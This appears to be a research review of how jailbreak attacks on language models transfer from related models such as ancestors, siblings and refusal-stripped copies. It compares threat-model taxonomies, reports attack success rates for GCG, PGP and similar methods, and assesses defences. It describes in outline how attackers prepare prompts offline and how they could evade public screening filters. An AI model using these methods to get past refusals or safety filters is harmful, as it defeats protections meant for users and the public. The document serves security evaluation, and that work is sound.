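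More generally, when a score subtracts a baseline, a worse baseline improves the score. If a third party publishes a stronger refusal-stripped model, S(R) rises and the target's contribution falls, even though the target is no safer. In Villa and colleagues' game, a model that gives invalid answers 90% of the time without an attacker can't have an adversarial advantage above 10 points. Dongol similarly finds that if an agent sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection leaks the same secret through another tool, the agent counts as secure. If the agent loses its permission to send the secret openly, it counts as insecure, because the reference agent no longer has a matching leak. Evaluators should therefore report S(T, R) alongside any difference.

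### Where the analogy with cryptography breaks down

In a related-key attack, the adversary knows everything except a key that the challenger drew at random. An aligned model has nothing that corresponds to this key. A developer may keep the weights secret, but can't replace them after a leak as one would replace a key, and retraining from the same base model would only produce another relative. The model's refusals also don't depend on secrecy, so an attacker who holds all the weights must still search for an input that gets past them, and nobody knows how long the best search would take.

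*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) formalizes a version of this search as the problem of deciding whether a model can produce a jailbroken response with sufficient likelihood under a given sampling method. An attacker with enough computation could solve it by exhaustive search, just as they could try every key to a cipher. But cryptographers have reasons to believe that no attack is much faster than exhaustive search, and they can make the search harder by lengthening the key. So far, alignment has nothing like key length to increase. The adapted game can be used to measure a rate for known attacks, but not to argue that unknown attacks will do little better.

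A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build test cases on the small model GPT-2 in which some input was certain to produce a given rare output, then ran two automated attacks on them. The better attack found a working input in 11.1% of cases and the other in 3.1%. When the attacks could control ten times as many tokens, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. On an ordinary benchmark, GPT-2 would have looked robust even though a working attack was certain to exist. Attacks have improved since 2023, but the problem remains. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success.

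The winning condition is also less exact than a cipher's. Villa and colleagues' game depends on a test for valid answers that they say nobody can implement. *SelfGrader* assumes a reliable judge. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked this assumption in their own field by planting mistakes in technical answers. A keyword rubric from earlier work caught 10.5% of the mistakes, and their improved method caught 50.9%.

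Some of this error is harmless in a comparison. If the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same in the two conditions under comparison, then

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

If the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both conditions, a true gain of 30 points appears as 21. The judge can create a false gain if its error rates differ between conditions, as with the two equally vulnerable systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. This probably affects the target's contribution more than the gain from relatedness, because measuring the target's contribution often involves comparing texts written by two different models.

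In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think that these difficulties are fundamental. Harm has no formal definition, attackers may send any input, and no existing defence provides quantifiable security. They advise researchers who want scientific understanding to work on narrow, well-defined sub-problems. The adapted game is probably best understood with that advice in mind. It comes fairly close to a cryptographic game when the list of relatives and the budget are fixed and a program can check whether the attacker reached the goal, such as getting a planted password out of the system. If the goal is "harmful content", the game mainly makes the evaluator's assumptions explicit.

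Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. In their construction, an attacker hides an encrypted request in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to complete the long chain of calculations needed to decrypt it, but the filter does not. The proof therefore rests on a hardness assumption, but one that favours the attacker. They prove a similar result for filters on the model's output.

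Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when attackers used a supposedly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal over $60 million. Villa and colleagues are unconvinced by the output-filter result because it needs a modified model that sends hidden messages and a standard of harm designed to react to them. The theorems rule out a guarantee that filters will work for every possible model. They do not establish how well a filter works for a particular target, and they do not involve relatives.

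In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) suggest that better alignment may help attackers, because a model with a sharper internal distinction between good and bad behaviour may be easier to flip from one to the other. They also cite a theoretical result that long enough prompts can amplify any remaining misalignment. The result guarantees that such a prompt exists but doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find it within a given budget. The paradox is a conjecture, which they support with illustrations rather than a controlled comparison. If it is right, publishing the weights of a well-aligned sibling would come close to publishing those of a refusal-stripped one, and an evaluator should count both among the relatives available to the attacker.

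## What existing jailbreak threat-model taxonomies record and omit

To run the game described above, an evaluator has to state six things about the attacker: their access to the target, which related models they hold, their access to each of those models, what they know about how the models are related, their budget, and their goal. Published jailbreak taxonomies nearly always cover access to the target, and some cover goals in detail. Most mention a model the attacker runs locally only as a tool for certain attacks, and don't record where it came from.

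### What "white-box" and "black-box" cover

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts several dozen published attacks by what the attacker knows about the target. Its white-box class ranges from attackers who see only token probabilities to attackers who retrain the model. Mia, Wu and colleagues (September 2026), who survey 116 jailbreak attacks with a focus on agents, also count access to the scores behind token probabilities as white-box. But *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) describes an attack that reads the target's token probabilities and calls one version black-box, because the attacker never sees the weights. Ogawa and colleagues would call the same attacker grey-box.

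Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition of NIST's taxonomy in March 2025. Its general definition of white-box access requires knowledge of the training data, so an attacker who knows a model's parameters but not its data is grey-box. Developers of open-weight language models seldom disclose all their training data, so many attacks that other papers call white-box would be grey-box under this definition. The chapter on generative AI uses a looser definition, which requires full knowledge of the system, including the weights. It also lists what attackers can control: the training data, the queries, the outside documents that the model reads, or the model itself. This list is more informative than a white-, grey- or black-box label. For example, a claim of resistance to "black-box attacks" doesn't show whether the developer tested attackers who can read token probabilities, and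 a similar list of attacker capabilities would help to clarify this.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) sorts attacks by the training weakness they exploit. Mismatched generalisation means that the model learned about a topic in pretraining that its safety training never covered. Competing objectives means that a request sets helpfulness against harmlessness. Lack of robustness means that safety training covered the topic too thinly for refusals to survive small changes to the input. A fourth category covers attacks that combine these weaknesses. Each attack is also labelled black-box or white-box.

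This scheme comes close to explaining why a base model might help an attacker. The base model has the knowledge from pretraining without the safety training, so an attacker can use it to find out what knowledge the target probably retains, though not which of those topics the safety training missed. But the taxonomy has no way to record that the attacker holds the base model. The tag also covers more than seeing the weights. Peláez-González and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves can write the opening of its answer, which commercial services generally forbid. An attacker may therefore have this control over a related model but not over the target.

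Existing taxonomies cover attackers' goals better. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that disrupt a service, make it malfunction, extract private information, or enable misuse. Mia and colleagues separate an attack's entry point, such as a retrieved web page or a stored memory, from its objective. They also distinguish an unsafe final answer from an unsafe plan, memory entry or tool call, since a filter can block the answer after an earlier step has already caused harm. In some of their tests, a Qwen model chose the tools and a Llama model wrote the final answer. An attacker might hold weights related to either model, so a threat model can need more than one entry for "access to the target".

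### Other models as a technique

Vassilev and colleagues discuss the attacker's other models under transferability. Typically, an attacker trains a substitute model, prepares attacks on it with full access, and then uses them on the target. In some of the work they cite, researchers trained the substitute on scores from querying the target, which makes it a distilled copy. In other work, they trained several substitutes without querying the target, so these may be unrelated to it. The taxonomy treats both as the same method. It also cites research that identified two main factors behind successful transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity, and how closely the models are related is not one of them.

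Those examples concern predictive models such as image classifiers. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can use open-weight models to attack closed systems, but they don't consider whether the two models are related.

Mia and colleagues allow black-box attackers to use "auxiliary attacker or surrogate models", which could mean anything from an unrelated chatbot to the target's own base model. They also mention saved checkpoints when describing an attack that starts on weaker checkpoints and works up to stronger ones. The survey classes this attack as white-box and lists the need for intermediate checkpoints among the limitations of such attacks, though this is not much of a limitation if the developer has published the checkpoints.

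Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by direction and give the copying of models its own class. A jailbreak runs from data to model, because a crafted input changes what the model does, while model extraction runs from model to model, because the attacker uses queries to build a copy. They point out that an attacker can then use the copy to craft adversarial inputs, but they treat this only as an interaction between two classes, so a jailbreak prepared on an extracted copy has no entry of its own.

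Some surveys also count making a related model as an attack on the target model. Wu and colleagues call fine-tuning on harmful examples the most invasive kind of white-box jailbreak, and Mia and colleagues list a method that finds and removes the internal signal behind a model's refusals. If attackers do either to weights they have downloaded, they get a copy with its refusals removed, while the developer's hosted model is unchanged. They may then use that copy to prepare attacks on the hosted model, but the surveys' labels do not record this second stage.

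### One attack under two taxonomies

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known 2023 attack, uses a model's gradients to search for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Wu and colleagues label it white-box in their table, which lists the open models Vicuna and LLaMA as its targets. In their discussion of GPT models, they describe a version that prepares prompts on several open models and then uses them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "without internal access". Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to access to different models, and a single label can't record both.

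An attacker could download the target's public base model, run GCG on it, and try the resulting prompts on the target through an ordinary chat service, adjusting them based on the replies. Under Mia and colleagues' definition, this is a black-box attack because the attacker never accesses the target's weights, gradients or probabilities. Tan and colleagues have a second column for the source model, on which the attacker prepares the prompts, so they would record black-box access to the target and white-box access to the source.

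If the attacker holds an unrelated company's model instead of the target's base model, Mia and colleagues' label doesn't change. The access levels in Tan and colleagues' table don't change either, but a note beside the source shows whether the target was derived from it. A claim that the target resists black-box attacks would appear to cover both attackers, even if the developer had tested only against the attacker with the unrelated model.

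### What a column for relatives reveals and merges

Tan and colleagues classify twenty attack methods, ten of which assume no-box access to the target. Three of those ten use no source model, three use a source model of any origin, and four use the model from which the target was derived. Three of these four come from research on image models, and Tan and colleagues built the fourth after finding that prompts transferred best from a target's ancestor. A taxonomy based only on target access would group all ten together, so readers would not see how little work on language models had addressed attackers who hold the target's ancestor.

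The column still merges several cases. A true base model would get the same entry as the aligned model that the table calls "pretrained". Every source model in the table is white-box, so the table has no example of an attacker who can only query a relative, such as an older version that the developer still serves. The attacker in this threat model may also fine-tune the downloaded model into further surrogates, which would be siblings of the target, but the table doesn't show this. It also omits the second language model that helps to write prompts in some black-box attacks. If that model were a refusal-stripped relative of the target, the attack's cell would still contain only a dash.

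Wang and colleagues compare six attacks by what each requires, and their table marks two as requiring "Pre-training Model Weights". Both steer an answer by comparing an unsafe model's predictions with a safe model's, but they use different related models. Emulated disalignment uses the target's base model. The weak-to-strong attack uses a smaller instruction-tuned model from the target's series and a copy of that small model fine-tuned to be unsafe, so it needs no base model. Keeping the base model private would therefore stop an outsider from running emulated disalignment as described, but would not prevent the weak-to-strong attack.

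The same table understates the work needed to obtain related models. It lists zero parameters to train for both attacks, assuming the attacker already has the unsafe models. That is reasonable for a public base model, but somebody has to fine-tune the small model for the weak-to-strong attack. JULI, the attack that Wang and colleagues propose, needs no unsafe model, but a related release can still help because the attack relies on knowing how the target divides text into tokens. For Google's closed Gemini models this is public, because the open Gemma models use the same tokenizer.

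Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's ancestor. Suppose instead that the attacker picks the right ancestor with probability q, and otherwise ends up preparing the attack on an unrelated model of equal ability. In the notation of the game, the expected gain is then

q × [S(T, R) − S(T, U)]

If q were 74%, the rate at which Ogawa and colleagues identified the right parent, the hypothetical 25-point gain for stealing a customer's address would fall to 18.5 points. An attacker with a larger budget could prepare prompts on every plausible ancestor and try them all, so the protection a model gets from keeping its lineage secret depends on the attack budget the evaluator sets.

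| Taxonomy | Access to target | Relatives held | Access to relatives | Knowledge of lineage | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | White-box or black-box | Not recorded; notes whether a paper reported transfer | Not recorded | Not recorded | Discussed in the text | Jailbreaks |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | White-box or black-box tag | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Jailbreaks, sorted by the weakness exploited |
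| Mia and colleagues | White-box or black-box | Surrogates and checkpoints mentioned as aids | Not recorded | Not recorded | Attack costs listed as limitations | Policy bypass in answers, plans, memory or tools |
| Vassilev and colleagues | White-, grey- or black-box, plus what the attacker controls | Substitute models, under transferability | White-box | Not recorded | Discussed in the text | Disruption, malfunction, loss of privacy or misuse |
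| Wang and colleagues | Weights or token probabilities | One row, which merges base models and siblings | Weights | Assumed | Running time and parameters to train | Harmful text |
| Tan and colleagues | White-, black- or no-box | One source model, marked if it is the target's ancestor | White-box | Assumed | Not recorded | Jailbreaks |

### Scores that are hard to interpret

Even with every column of a taxonomy filled in, the robustness score would still be in doubt. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that jailbreak research mixes the problem of deciding what a model should refuse with the problem of making sure it keeps refusing under attack. Some robustness benchmarks, for example, count copying copyrighted text as a failure. A model that was never trained to avoid this may copy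 text without any attack and still get a worse robustness score. Rando and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently.

Schwinn and colleagues start from a definition that worked fairly well for image classifiers. For a model f and an input x, it measures the largest change in output that an attacker can cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

Here C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and d is the distance between two outputs. Any attack gives a lower bound on δ*, because the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst input found. A proof of robustness gives an upper bound.

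White-box attacks on image classifiers generally broke undefended models completely, so a failed attack on a defended model was evidence that the defence worked. With language models, d is a matter of judgement, C(x) contains almost any text, and proofs have not scaled to such large models. Automated attacks have also been weak. Schwinn and colleagues report that these attacks often had success rates well below 100% against models with no special defence, and that human attackers still did better, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attack.

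A low attack success rate may also reflect a useless model. Two of the defences that Mia and colleagues tested had a 0% attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts, but they rejected all 250 harmless ones too.

The difficulty of two attacks is also hard to compare. Beyer and colleagues calculate that, for each harmful request, GCG by default uses 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes through the attacked model. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, uses about 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge. PAIR needs fewer passes, but it sends up to 60 queries to the target, which the developer can log and limit. An attacker who runs GCG on a related model sends none until a prompt is ready. A budget for the game should therefore count queries to the target separately from computation on the attacker's own machine.

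Small choices of setup also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several reasonable combinations of chat format, text filtering and numerical precision. The success rate varied from 71% to 85% when the model had a system message, and was 47% when it had none. Differences like these could produce a ten-point gain that an evaluator wrongly attributes to relatedness. The risk of this error seems greatest when an evaluator compares attacks prepared on a base model, which usually has no chat format, with attacks prepared on an aligned model, which has one.

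### The case for simple threat models

Schwinn and colleagues recommend that researchers study narrow problems whose outcomes are easy to check. They propose, for example, fine-tuning a model to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden trigger. Researchers would know in advance that a successful input exists, and they wouldn't need a judge to recognise success. This setup would suit experiments on attackers who hold related models. One group of attackers could receive the model from before that fine-tuning and another an unrelated model of equal ability, and the difference between the groups' success rates would estimate the gain from relatedness. The earlier model would not have been trained to withhold the key, so attackers holding it would still need access to the target to succeed.

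They also favour testing with full white-box access to the target, citing Kerckhoffs's principle. This is probably the best argument against listing related models. The worst case δ* depends on the target and the permitted inputs, and related models can only help an attacker find a bad input sooner. If a target withstood the best possible attack by someone with its full weights, its developer would have little need to know who held the base model.

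However, no evaluator can run the best possible attack, and related models may strengthen the attacks they can run. The attack that works up through weaker checkpoints suggests that related models can help even an attacker who has the target's weights. Outside researchers also can't run white-box tests on closed models. Schwinn and colleagues recall that GCG prompts prepared on open models worked on the largest proprietary models in 2023, and that updated versions of some of these models soon resisted them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter.

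A long list of relatives also creates many combinations of access to consider. Suppose an attacker may hold each of six kinds of relative as weights, as a service to query, or not at all, and may have any of four levels of access to the target. There are then 3^6 × 4 = 2,916 combinations, without counting differences in lineage, budget or goal. Evaluators don't need to test them all because, as with ciphers, a sound result against an attacker with more access also covers one with less. The number of tests therefore depends mainly on the strongest combinations of access that attackers could realistically have.

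Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified settings can mislead. They note that people jailbroke most leading models of the time just by rewording harmful requests, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A narrow test also leaves out the filters and monitoring that surround the model in real systems. Simplified settings seem right for experiments, where researchers can fix one related model and one easily checked goal, but they are less useful for supporting claims about deployed products because developers can't choose which related models their attackers hold.

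## Experiments that prepare attacks on an ancestor or family member

Tan and colleagues tested directly whether holding a target's ancestor helps an attacker. They took eight public chat models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families and fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The 40 resulting targets still refused almost every plainly worded harmful request. The attacker had the source's weights but no contact with the target. (The paper's first version let the attacker query the target. The current version treats query access as a separate case.)

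For each of 100 harmful requests, the attacker prepared a prompt on the source model. The researchers then tried it on the fine-tunes and used another language model to judge the responses. A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the source and the target, so an attack that often fails on the source can't have a high success rate, however weak the target is.

### What survives fine-tuning

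Tan and colleagues started with GCG and found that prompts prepared on the model a target was fine-tuned from transferred to that target better than prompts prepared on other source models. To find out why some prompts still work after fine-tuning, they looked at the source model's hidden states, the internal values it computes as it processes a prompt. They recorded which GCG prompts also worked on particular fine-tunes, then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict this from the source's hidden states alone. Using hidden states from roughly the middle layers of Llama-2-7B onwards, the probe was right at least about 75% of the time on a fine-tune not used in its training. This held even when the new fine-tune was the mathematics model and the training data included no other mathematics model.

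So the source model already contains some information about which prompts will transfer. It is less clear whether the probe has found the cause of transfer. Two classifiers more flexible than the linear probe predicted transfer slightly better, with accuracies of 81% and 83%, but attacks guided by them succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time, compared with 69% for the linear probe.

Tan and colleagues used this finding to build an attack called Probe-Guided Projection (PGP). It searches for text that makes the source comply and also moves its hidden states in the direction that the probe associates with transfer. Training the probe requires example fine-tunes, so in the main experiments the attacker held four siblings of the target as well as its ancestor. PGP can work with fewer siblings, and against one fine-tune of Llama-2-7B it reached 59% with one sibling and 67% with three.

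For six of the sources, the table gives average success rates over the five fine-tunes. AutoDAN is an attack that repeatedly mutates candidate prompts and keeps the best.

| Source of the targets | GCG prepared on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | GCG prepared on the targets' source | PGP prepared on the targets' source | GCG with the target's weights | AutoDAN with the target's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
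| Llama-2-7B | 40.2% | 24.4% | 69.6% | 47.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% | 29.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.4% | 12.4% | 75.8% | 34.8% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 19.0% | 17.2% | 89.0% | 43.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 30.0% | 86.2% | 59.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 9.8% | 24.4% | 67.2% | 65.0% | 53.6% |

The first two columns of results allow a rough estimate of the gain from relatedness. Over the six sources outside the Llama 2 family (four of them in the table), GCG prompts from the target's own source succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, compared with 10.6% for prompts from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The 13-point gain may not come from relatedness alone, because the second attack had to find text that worked on two models at once, and one of them, Llama-2-7B, is hard to jailbreak.

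With PGP, an attacker who holds the wrong source model is often still dangerous. Tan and colleagues report success rates above 60% for many pairings of a source with another source's fine-tune. Prompts prepared on Qwen-7B worked better against a DeepSeek fine-tune than against Qwen-7B's own. By contrast, prompts prepared on Llama-2-13B succeeded for 62% of requests on its own fine-tune and about 37% on the others, even though most of the others are easier to jailbreak. Relatedness usually helped, but how much varied greatly between pairs of models.

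### White-box scores that are not upper bounds

On the fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B, PGP succeeded 69.6% of the time without any contact with the target, while GCG succeeded 47.4% of the time with the target's full weights. An attacker with the weights can also download the public source model and run PGP, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least 69.6% of the time. The 47.4% measures how well one search method did, and a developer who had published it as the worst case would have understated the attack success rate by at least 22 points.

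PGP's lead over GCG comes partly from better transfer and partly from being a stronger attack on the source model. On the source model Llama-2-7B, PGP succeeded on 87% of requests and GCG on 45%. About 80% of PGP's successes then carried over to the fine-tunes, compared with 54% of GCG's. However, AutoDAN beat PGP on the fine-tunes of four of the eight sources when run with the target's weights.

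Attacks with only query access rarely succeeded against the same Llama-2-7B fine-tunes. PAIR never succeeded, and TAP, a similar attack, succeeded about 4% of the time. When Tan and colleagues let PGP query the target as well, its success rate rose from 69.6% to 79.4%. A developer who tested these targets only with PAIR and TAP would not have learned how vulnerable they were to PGP.

Some of the successes counted in the 69.6% are weak answers. Two people read 50 of PGP's successes against one Llama-2-7B fine-tune and found that 37 contained specific, usable harmful content. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete. If only specific, usable answers counted, the score on that fine-tune would fall from 69% to about 51%.

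The targets were also very close relatives of their sources. Each had one pass of fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset, whereas a company might train its product for much longer. Tan and colleagues varied the training, and PGP's success rate stayed fairly stable. A further round of reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points. On two 70-billion-parameter models, the success rate was between 52% and 64%, but those targets were even closer to their sources because the fine-tuning froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on.

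### Aligned ancestors and base models

All eight source models were already aligned chat models, so the experiment is good evidence that a fine-tuned model inherits weaknesses in its parent's refusals. It is not evidence about attackers who hold an unaligned base model, because that model has no trained refusals to practise attacks on.

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured how much there is to practise on. Just before a model writes the first word of its answer, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Li and Liu subtracted the score of the best compliant opening from the score of the best refusal, so a positive gap means that the model leans towards refusing. They compared base and aligned versions of three small models on 520 harmful requests:

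| Model | Median gap, base version | Median gap, aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 |

The gap was wider in the aligned version for at least 97.5% of requests in each family. For a typical request to succeed, an attacker has to shift the scores by less than 1 unit on the base version of Llama-3.2-1B and by nearly 13 on the aligned version. Text that is just strong enough for the base model could easily fail on the aligned one. Tan and colleagues' method of finding prompts that defeat the source model and reusing them therefore seems poorly suited to base models, though an attacker might still learn other things from one.

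### Why other researchers found little transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy reached a very different result in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), where attacks transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. They used GCG to find "triggers", each a single string that an attacker appends to every request, and tested each trigger on the same 25 requests. They measured how much each trigger increased harmful answers compared with the same requests without it. Triggers prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco models caused almost no increase on the six models trained with human or AI preferences, which came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Triggers did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models in either direction.

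Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 study that introduced GCG, and they got similar results on that study's models. They therefore attribute their different conclusion mainly to testing a wider range of models.

Kinship probably explains part of the disagreement with Tan and colleagues. The 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models have the same developer and much the same training recipe, but neither started from the other's weights. Tan and colleagues' attack transferred to targets that had started from the source model's weights and inherited its refusals. One of Meade and colleagues' results suggests that the refusals are the important part. They prepared triggers on 21 sets of source models, including three models that they had fine-tuned from the Llama-2-7B base model, one of them on the chat version's own answers. These three siblings of the Llama-2-7B chat model had learned to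 refuse separately from it. Even the best of the 21 sets produced almost no transfer to the chat model, so sharing a base model was not enough for this attack to work.

The three sibling models were also much easier to jailbreak, which weakens that comparison. Meade and colleagues found that models aligned only by supervised fine-tuning refused ordinary harmful requests, but the search needed only a few steps to find triggers that worked on them. An attacker who develops a trigger on such a model may stop searching before finding one strong enough for a better-defended target.

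The type of attack matters at least as much as how closely the models are related. A trigger that has to work on 25 different requests is harder to find than a separate prompt for each one. Triggers that Meade and colleagues prepared directly on the Llama-2-13B chat model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average. Tan and colleagues prepared a separate prompt for each request, and their GCG attack succeeded 24% of the time on the same model. An attack that fails on the source model can't show whether the target shares the source's weaknesses. Sample size also matters, because zero successes on 25 requests is compatible with a true success rate as high as 11%.

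The choice of judge explains less of the difference in results. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier that flags toxic text whether or not it answers the request, and they cut answers off after 64 tokens. Tan and colleagues judged whether the answer carried out the specific harmful request. These choices could change a score considerably, but the two groups' results agree where their experiments overlap. Tan and colleagues' GCG prompts from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B succeeded only 0.6% of the time against fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B. Meade and colleagues also found no transfer to the 7B Llama 2 chat model when they switched to the keyword-based judge of the 2023 study.

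### From small models to large ones

Li and Liu did find transfer between models of different sizes in the same family. They searched for short, natural-sounding texts that move a model from refusing a request to complying with it, using only the smallest aligned model in each of three families. The search took about two minutes per family on one data-centre processor. They then added the texts, unchanged, to requests for models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each family had eight texts, and a request counted as a success if any of the eight worked. Success rates across 13 models ranged from 38% to 95%.

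Much of the new method's success depends on having eight tries. With one try, the new method, GCG and a string of random characters all averaged about 31%, because all three also included a fixed phrase that nudges the model into a compliant opening. With eight tries, the new method averaged 76.9%, GCG 64.7% and random strings 54.4%. The new method did better because its texts tended to fail on different requests, so when one failed, another often worked. Against Qwen2.5-72B it reached 37.9%, while neither of the other methods exceeded 5%. The GCG strings also came from a small member of the family, so this result fits Meade and colleagues' finding that GCG triggers transfer poorly between model sizes.

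The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of relatedness, so the 37.9% can't be read as a gain from it. Texts from the three families reached 92.7% on Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, which is higher than on most of the family members. Within the Qwen family, texts prepared on a Qwen2.5 model did far better against the next-generation Qwen3 models than against the large Qwen2.5 model. The target's own resistance seems to have mattered more than how closely it was related to the source. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the texts reached 5.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.0% for the compliant opening alone.

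### Refusal-stripped models as attack writers

An attacker can also use a related model to write the attack. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) removed the refusals from six models and had each of them write jailbreaks for two aligned targets, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The attacker could query the target. For each of 200 harmful goals, the model writing the jailbreaks had up to 20 attempts and received a score for each one.

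Halloran removed refusals in two ways, by retraining on data that included some harmful examples and by editing the weights. Retraining often damaged the model's ability, and in half of the tests it made the model a worse attacker than the original. Editing the weights improved every model as an attacker. The results for four of the edited models allow a fairly good test of kinship, because each target has two related and two unrelated writers:

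| Edited model that wrote the attacks | Success against Llama-3.1-8B | Success against Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning version of Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 88.5% |

Against Llama-3.1-8B, the target's own stripped copy did no better than a stripped Qwen model half its size. The most successful writer against it was the unrelated Qwen reasoning model. Averaging over both targets cancels out differences in the writers' ability and the targets' weakness. On average, the first two writers succeeded 67.9% of the time against related targets and 65.1% against unrelated ones, a gain of about 3 points. For the two reasoning models, the gain was between 5 and 6 points. With 200 goals per test, both gains are within sampling error of zero.

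For this kind of attack, the attacking model's ability and willingness seem to matter much more than its ancestry. Removing Qwen3-4B's refusals raised its success against its own aligned original from 41.4% to 70.8%, but removing Llama-3.1-8B's raised its success against its original only from 61.5% to 64.9%. Comparing a relative whose refusals have been removed with an unrelated model that still refuses would therefore overstate the benefit of relatedness. Llama-3.1-8B graded every attempt, including those against itself, which also makes the scores less reliable.

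The small gain makes sense because a model that writes persuasive text in response to scores uses little information about the target's internals and can learn directly from the target's answers. GCG and PGP instead rely on the source model's gradients or hidden states, which resemble the target's only if the two models are related.

### Defences against transferred attacks

Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against PGP. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text had no effect, because PGP's prompts read fairly naturally. Circuit breakers, which retrain the model to disrupt harmful internal states, worked best on Llama-2-7B fine-tunes, reducing PGP's success rate from 69.6% to 54.6%.

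The same paper proposes a defence, PGP-Guard, for a company that builds on a public model. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders the model's internal units and rescales parts of its attention layers, with compensating changes elsewhere so that its outputs don't change. PGP's success rate against the fine-tuned models fell to 18.2% for Llama-2-7B, and to between 16% and 34% across all eight source models. Mathematics accuracy was about the same, and the share of syntactically valid code fell by 3 to 4 points. When an attacker guessed ten random rearrangements and prepared attacks on a model fine-tuned from each, the best guess gave an average success rate of 29.9%.

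Tan and colleagues explain that the attacker can no longer exploit the public model's internal representations, but this is incomplete. The attack works through text, and the disguised model responds to text exactly as the public one does. Before fine-tuning starts, any prompt that jailbreaks one must also jailbreak the other. The protection must therefore arise because the new starting point changes the course of fine-tuning. Rescaling could cause this, but reordering alone should not, since standard training methods treat all units alike. It is hard to know how far to rely on the result until someone tests rescaling and reordering separately and tests the protected models against other attacks.

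Li and Liu tested defences that don't depend on the target's ancestry. When Llama Guard 3 checked the models' answers, the success of their eight texts fell from 76.9% to 17.5%. They also retrained two models to refuse requests that contained four of the texts, then tested the other four. On a 7B model, success with the new texts fell to 1.5%, and a fresh search found nothing that worked. On a 0.5B model, the new texts still succeeded 63.8% of the time. They used only one training configuration, so the results show that this retraining can sometimes protect against new texts but don't establish when it will.

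*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models as a warning signal. Before a prompt reaches the large target model, a small model writes 20 draft answers. The system blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 flags more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe. The small models had as few as 125 million parameters and were unrelated to most of the targets. Jailbreaks prepared on large models didn't always work on the small ones, but harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts were evidence of a harmful prompt.

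The drafts lowered the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with letting Llama Guard 2 read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN. The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 alone, and caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Waiting for and checking the target's full answer could take more than five minutes on the largest model.

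The small model may produce unsafe drafts even if it doesn't share the target's weaknesses. OPT-125M, one of the two small models in the main tests, is a base model with no refusals to bypass, so it may produce unsafe text just because the prompt is about something harmful. If so, the defence depends less on attacks transferring between models, which is an advantage. The defence's main weakness is that the small models and Llama Guard 2 are all public. Cai and colleagues argue that differences in vocabulary between the small model and the target make it hard to write a prompt that fools the small model and jailbreaks the target. But an attacker who knows which small model the company uses can test prompts against the whole screen on a private machine, then send the target only the ones that pass.

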